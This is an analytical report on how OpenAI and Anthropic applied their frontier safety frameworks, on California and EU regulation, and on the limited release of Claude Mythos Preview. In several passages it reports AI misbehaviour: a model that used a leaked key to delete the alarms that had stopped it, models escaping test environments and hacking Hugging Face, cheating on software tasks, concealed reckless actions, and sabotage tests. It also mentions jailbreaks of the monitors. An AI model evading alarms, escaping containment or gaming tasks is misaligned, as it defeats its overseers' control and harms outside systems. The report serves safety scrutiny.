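Under the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. OpenAI used one test for each skill.

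GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking puzzles, and only slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). It improved most in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from its predecessor's 8. In one early run, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake, used it to delete the alarms, and completed the attack.

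OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had weaker defences than a hardened target. As it had with ChatGPT agent in biology, OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule that rating out.

Because of the finding, OpenAI added a two-stage monitor for conversations about hacking, sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. Testers found six universal jailbreaks for the monitor in 1,375 hours of work, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the testers' six jailbreaks, because it could still detect and ban people who used them.

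### One clause, two readings

Those safeguards deal with misuse by customers, but the framework also covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. A model that is good at hacking could break out of the environment where OpenAI's staff use it, or disable the systems that monitor it. At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI therefore requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment".

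The clause appears in a table with separate columns for the capability threshold, the risk it creates and the safeguards required. The Midas Project reads this to mean that a model that reaches the threshold needs every safeguard listed, and that the risk column only gives the reason for them.

OpenAI reads the risk column as limiting the requirement. The column describes two dangers: more and larger cyberattacks by malicious people, and a model that bypasses OpenAI's own controls. The description of the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a series of actions without human direction, long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. OpenAI argued that because the misalignment safeguards address only the second danger, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex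 lacked this capability.

Other parts of the framework give some support to both sides. OpenAI lists a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously among the arguments that a formal safeguards report can include. This suggests that the company should make that argument in the report and can't use it to skip the report. But a separate entry on long-range autonomy lists a misalignment report as the response to that ability, which fits OpenAI's account better. Even that entry, read literally, requires a report whenever a model is High in any area.

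The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is a believable account of what the drafters meant, since there is little point in guarding against a danger that cannot yet arise. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were always necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

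In practice, the two readings differ mostly in how much OpenAI had to prove. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to defend that claim in a formal report before using the model widely inside the company. Under OpenAI's own reading, a judgement by its experts was enough. OpenAI told Nolan that those experts included the Safety Advisory Group.

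### Was the model too limited to need the safeguard?

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The evidence was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, a report by the security company Irregular, found lasting weaknesses in the model's long-term planning. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

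Apollo Research had also tested the model's ability to sabotage AI research when told to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo cautioned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. However, Apollo's tasks were short, and Apollo found that the model seldom deceived anyone unprompted.

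OpenAI was more cautious about the model's hacking ability than about its long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no good evidence of that ability, even though its tests for autonomy were worse than its tests for hacking. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the model would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even under the company's own reading of its rules.

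The state of OpenAI's preparations may help explain the difference. Its protections against misuse had taken months to build and were ready for the launch. Its monitoring of internal use only checked the model's work afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. When the biology findings of 2025 came in, Anthropic and OpenAI both had the required protections ready. This time OpenAI had only the misuse protections ready, and it read its rule in a way that did not require the internal ones. OpenAI first published that reading in the system card for the model that benefited from it, though this doesn't prove the reading was insincere.

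### What California law requires

The law behind the complaint is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework, and they may not make misleading statements about whether they do. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

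The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) limits the penalty for breaking any of these duties to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so The Midas Project could complain but not bring a case itself.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also required developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. That change matters for GPT-5.3-Codex because the missing safeguard concerned internal use, which the public can see least. Lawmakers also exempted misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. OpenAI could probably use that exemption to defend its public explanation of an ambiguous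 clause, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A developer can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it later, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the dispute under SB 53 by loosening the clause before the launch, as long as it did so openly.

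### What happened to the complaint and the clause

There is no public sign that any authority acted on the complaint. In February the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to state its meaning more explicitly in a future version of the framework, but the April 2025 version, which contains the disputed clause, is still current.

The document with legal force changed in May 2026, however, when OpenAI published a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. The new document defines a level of hacking ability in almost the same words as High, but it doesn't attach any particular safeguard to that level. Instead, it commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures that keep risks "acceptable". It covers internal use only "in some cases". The Midas Project could not have based its February complaint on this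 text, which lacks the clause the complaint relied on.

OpenAI had ordinary reasons to write a second document. California and the European Union define the risks and models they cover in their own ways, and one text written for both is easier to maintain. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. But with two documents, the more specific promises are now mainly in the Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 probably doesn't enforce.

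The argument about the safeguard resumed in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. The attack shows that the danger described in the framework's risk column was close when OpenAI decided that the safeguard could wait, although it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, since newer models carried out the attack.

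This time an authority acted. The California Attorney General's Office announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI in September, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and the state sued in November. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation.

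These claims remain unproven. If the state wins, though, general consumer law may make companies' safety promises enforceable even where SB 53 does not cover them. The July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation.

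### New York and the European Union

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315. The Next Web describes both as stronger than California's law, and OpenAI supported them. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the three states' approach into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of severe harm, and under its code of practice they prepare technical documentation for EU officials to review, as CIO Dive notes. Nolan reports that the duty to have a safety framework took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever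 is higher. According to news reports in December 2026, the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers think the Commission would be overreaching, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. The exemption makes sense because developers would find it harder to discover what their models can do if they had to meet every legal duty before running an experiment. The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that exists only inside the company and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had released by the time it disclosed the incident. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission's new powers will have little effect at the stage where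 these incidents began.

### How much do the laws impose?

SB 53 creates a limited kind of imposed use. Before a test leads to a safeguard, a company has to choose the test, decide what the result means, and apply a rule that it wrote itself. The law mainly governs the last step. When the US government tied school funding to evidence about drug education, it decided which programmes counted as effective, whereas California lets each developer make the equivalent decision for itself.

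Penalizing a company for breaking its own rules also gives it a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. The Preparedness Framework's clause was specific enough for outsiders to accuse OpenAI of ignoring it. A promise of "appropriate" measures carries much less legal risk. A law of this kind could therefore make published rules less informative, although one company's second document is weak evidence that this is happening.

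Lawmakers had reasons for leaving so much to the companies. Hacking tests go out of date within months, so a test written into law might soon be useless. Politics also mattered, because Newsom had vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing for some models before release. The law does give a company's published framework more weight. Without the law, OpenAI could have ignored The Midas Project. A large AI company may also worry more about a court finding that it broke its own safety rules than about a million-dollar penalty.

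The European approach could constrain companies more, because officials can test a model and dispute the company's account of its risks without waiting for it to break a promise. California's courts could also make vague wording less useful to companies by interpreting unclear terms in a safety framework against the company that wrote it, as judges often do in contract disputes. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex until it changed the clause.

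## Anthropic's scaling policy: when the rule changes as the threshold comes near

OpenAI kept its disputed clause and argued about what it meant, whereas Anthropic has more often rewritten its rules. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it made some of the changes just as a model was nearing the relevant threshold. A company might make such a change because it doesn't like what the rule would soon require. Or it may have learned from its tests that the rule was badly written, which would be conceptual use.

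### The 2023 promise and its first rewrite

Under the original policy, Anthropic had to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic later summarized this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The original policy described the protections for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. Anthropic hoped that by the time models reached those levels, governments would be helping with protections that no company could manage alone.

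In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy's fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also downgraded one threshold, the ability to survive and spread without human help, to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing instead of stricter protections. A critique titled *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the new text covered only the theft of a model's weights, while the old text had also covered a model copying itself out.

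Besides the missed deadline, Anthropic disclosed other lapses in the policy's first year. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one area the company had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

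As Anthropic made its policy more flexible, it dropped one early commitment. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", but in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 with ASL-4 only partly defined. It had defined the abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, but not the protections, which take the longest to prepare. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

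### A narrower security standard eight days before a launch

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote specifying which thieves the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff working for a government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights from a skilled engineer who decided alone to steal them.

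Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its public log and did not explain there why it was needed. The rest of the standard stayed in place, including controls that hinder all insiders, such as requiring a second person's approval. The exclusion still mattered, because skilled employees are among the people best placed to take the weights.

If Anthropic had left the footnote alone, it would have had to meet the wider standard, delay Opus 4 or break its own policy. Outsiders don't know whether it already met the old wording. It may have done so and found the measures too expensive to keep up, or a late review may have shown that it fell short. After months of building these controls, the company may also have discovered that the earlier footnote promised more than anyone could deliver. But a protection can be hard to build and still be necessary, and the biology results that had led Anthropic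 to adopt ASL-3 were just as worrying after the amendment.

### When the tests could no longer rule anything out

Anthropic next had difficulty with a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company feared that such models could speed up AI development until its methods for assessing risk no longer worked. Under the policy then in force, a model over this threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

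As in biology, Anthropic had relied on automated tests to rule the ability out. By November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, most scores were too high for that. The model scored 0.604 on a set of small research projects, just over the cutoff of 0.6. It sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 16.5, compared with 4 for an expert's solution. It fell short on a few tasks, such as the harder part of a compiler-writing test. Anthropic argued that these were short exercises, and that a junior researcher also has to work independently for weeks and collaborate with colleagues.

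So the company asked its staff. It surveyed them about Opus 4.5, and again about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's programming tool | 16, including people from general research and infrastructure |
| Result needed to rule the ability out, set beforehand | Under half think it can replace a junior researcher, and median productivity is less than tripled | None |
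| Said it could replace an entry-level researcher, or soon would | 0 | 5 at first, 0 in Anthropic's final count |
| Median estimated gain in productivity | 100% | 100% |

The survey supplemented the tests for Opus 4.5. Anthropic wrote that its decision for Opus 4.6 rested "primarily" on the survey, because the model had passed most of the automated tests and they no longer provided useful evidence. Participants were asked whether better tools could probably enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

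Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then announced that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic had a sensible reason to change who took part. It wanted to know about the whole range of jobs, and heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about it. Dropping the preset result is harder to defend, because it left the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide what the answers meant after seeing them.

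Anthropic admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's use of a staff survey after the rule-out tests had failed, and thought the decision-making system had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

The survey mattered less than this suggests, though. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Such a report was the same kind of case that AI R&D-4 required. Anthropic published the one on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the launch. If the survey had indicated that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would probably have needed the report a few days earlier, but it would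 not have needed stronger security.

### What METR agreed with and disputed

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments that spring, with access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but was less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

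Anthropic had looked for hidden goals partly by putting the model in simulated situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in more than 10% of its attempts at a set of long software tasks. The evaluators took the cheating as a sign that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other bad behaviour, and were unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. They also doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

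Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of these criticisms, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of these, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR kept its main objections, which were to the survey and to the tests for hidden goals.

METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. Its lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low.

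The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Anthropic told participants that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed ASL-4, and it placed the key question under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But METR learned that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

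METR also disputed an assumption behind the threshold. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of research. Showing that a model cannot completely replace a researcher therefore doesn't rule out the danger Anthropic had in mind.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible sign of such automation. The evidence from public use did not yet exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but the evidence it published was too weak to support it.

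The reviews came out in March and May, long after the launch, so they could improve Anthropic's documents but not its release decision. Anthropic could also veto their publication, a right METR hopes to end in future arrangements. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR's only redaction was a rewording of one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, though developers including Anthropic give it access to their models (METR, 2026).

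### Version 3 and the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the entire policy. Under the previous version, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. The new version separates the protections Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

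Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology it still had only "cannot rule out" findings, and more powerful models had arrived before longer laboratory studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the protections it had envisaged for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

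Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached those levels. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

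In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the old policy with producing better safeguards and encouraging other companies to write frameworks, but thought Anthropic had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither applies if several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless,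 and Anthropic says it needs the new policy for roughly those circumstances.

Anthropic also made the threshold for AI research much higher. A model used to meet it by being able to replace an entry-level researcher, but now it must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. However, a new threshold for sabotage covers models with only moderate autonomy if a company relies on them heavily and gives them access to sensitive systems. Anthropic plans to report on sabotage risk for all the models this threshold covers, so it now has to address the danger that AI R&D-4 was meant to address at a lower level of ability than before.

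Readers soon noticed that "two years into one" could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. The difference mattered because the median participant in both staff surveys had already reported a doubling of productivity, so under the productivity interpretation Opus 4.5 might already have crossed the new threshold. Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable, since research also depends on computing power and people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. Anthropic also made it clearer in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though a company can do that without a policy.

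Anthropic did not have to pause when version 3 took effect. It had judged that Opus 4.6 was below the higher thresholds, and the next threshold for AI research would have required only the kind of report it was already writing. The old promise would have become harder to keep later, when a model could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic would then have had to protect its models against theft by states, and to stop if it could not.

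### Telling evasion from learning

The date of a change is the easiest evidence to check. A company that loosens a limit days before a launch invites suspicion that the launch was the reason, and the May 2025 amendment looks worst when judged by timing. Version 3 looks better because Anthropic changed its promise before any model had triggered a pause. But an early change is less reassuring if the company could foresee the result. When it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold.

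A rule change is more credible if the company explained the problem with the rule before it had the result. In one of Anthropic's virology trials, experts used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning. It said in November 2025 that this threshold was highly conservative and might change. In February, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect that model. It will make the warning harder to trigger in future, though. In November, before it published any results for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also said that its tests of AI research ability were nearing the limit of their usefulness and promised the sabotage reports.

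Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy provides little approval by people with no stake in the launch, which would be strong evidence of good faith. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who already decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since the October 2024 rewrite, the policy has not fixed the tests in advance, so Anthropic could change its staff survey without amending the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The trust had not used that power for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

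The best way to tell learning from evasion is to check whether the new rule could still stop a model. A company that learns its threshold was badly drawn should draw a better one and keep the consequence of crossing it. By this standard, the change in how Anthropic assessed AI research ability was mostly learning. The survey was poor evidence, but the company kept the main duty attached to the threshold and extended it to models that might not have crossed it. The footnote of May 2025 looks more like evasion on a small scale. Anthropic dropped a required protection just before it had to provide it, and its public log contained no finding that the protection was unnecessary.

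Version 3 combines the two. Anthropic learned from years of ambiguous results that its thresholds were hard to apply, and replacing them was conceptual use. But no test result showed that a pause would be the wrong response to a dangerous model. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause because of its competitors and the lack of regulation. It may be right that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good. Even so, its executives will now usually decide whether to stop after a finding that would once have obliged the company to do so.

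In version 3 of its scaling policy, Anthropic says it will try not to weaken its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". A developer could make such a promise easier to check by holding the model it is about to release to the old rule and applying the new one only to later models. If Anthropic had done this in May 2025, it would have had to show that Opus 4 met the original security standard or postpone the launch.

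## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it would not sell it to the general public. The company's testers had found the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations, so that they could repair important software first. When earlier findings had affected a launch, companies had mostly added safeguards and still released the product.

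### What Anthropic found

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's security testers reported that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in both skills (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). They gave the model the source code of real programs and briefly told it to look for a vulnerability. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for hacking and attributed the ability to general improvements in programming,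 reasoning and autonomy.

The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. The table compares the two models on Anthropic's tests and on a simulated attack from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
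| Open-source programs, fully up to date, that the model took over completely | 0 | 10 |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average progress | 16 of 32 steps | 22 of 32 steps |

Some of these tests were easier than real attacks. In the Firefox test, Anthropic had switched off several of the browser's normal defences, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than older models when the testers removed those flaws. It was also the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

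In June, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Its paper *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations had more than tripled by May, but Anthropic had just paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort.

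So the finding about exploits was better supported, and it also worried Anthropic most. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call it "one of our primary motivations" for the limited release.

### A decision the policy did not require

Through a limited-access programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage for these participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, but thought attackers might benefit first, while old flaws remained open. It gave defenders a head start to try to shorten that period.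 Anthropic monitored how partners used the model but did not block their requests, because people who repair software often need to do the same things as people who attack it.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to keep the model from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had assessed the model under this policy, its safety framework, for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It covered hacking in a separate section of the system card.

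Anthropic therefore chose to withhold the model even though its own rules allowed its release. That is to the company's credit, but it also means that different executives could have released Mythos Preview in April without breaking the policy. No rule specified what had to change before a similar model could go on sale.

The restriction also did not apply to Anthropic. Its staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had never done before. It wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it now used the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

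This could be consistent, since Anthropic mainly feared what attackers would do with the model. But internal use also had dangers. Early versions occasionally took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but thought it probably posed a greater risk of harmful misbehaviour than any earlier model because it was much more capable.

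### General release two months later

Anthropic had no plans to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. A progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company had strong enough safeguards yet. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said much the same on 2 June, when it announced access for about 150 more organizations. Anthropic released a model of this class to the public a week later.

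Anthropic called the new model Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). When a user asks about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Only vetted users could get Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. OpenAI similarly restricts its own hacking functions (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

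It is unclear what changed in that week. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for cruder ones than it had been waiting for. It had written that the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. Fable 5 avoids much of that difficulty by routing the whole subject to another model. Anthropic never published a standard for "strong enough", so outsiders can't check whether Fable 5 met it.

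Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both models down for everyone to comply (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the company said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. This was imposed use, because the government had the power to make Anthropic act on a finding about a safeguard even though the company disagreed about what the finding meant.

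The models' successors later went on sale. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks than the public gets, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws and, in controlled tests, less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* indicates that the public version, Fable 5.2, has safeguards switched on. By December anyone could use a model of this class for most work, but Anthropic still reserved the full hacking ability for people it had vetted.

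### How many flaws had been repaired

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures on a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures, which cover all Claude models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
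| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic also had many possible flaws it had not yet reported. Its models had produced 37,966 candidates in all. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, only 15 more than in September. The ledger probably lags behind, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. On either count, most of the reported flaws remained open.

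People can't check and repair flaws as fast as the models find them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for unverified reports. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by late May and thousands more by autumn, which left more of the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

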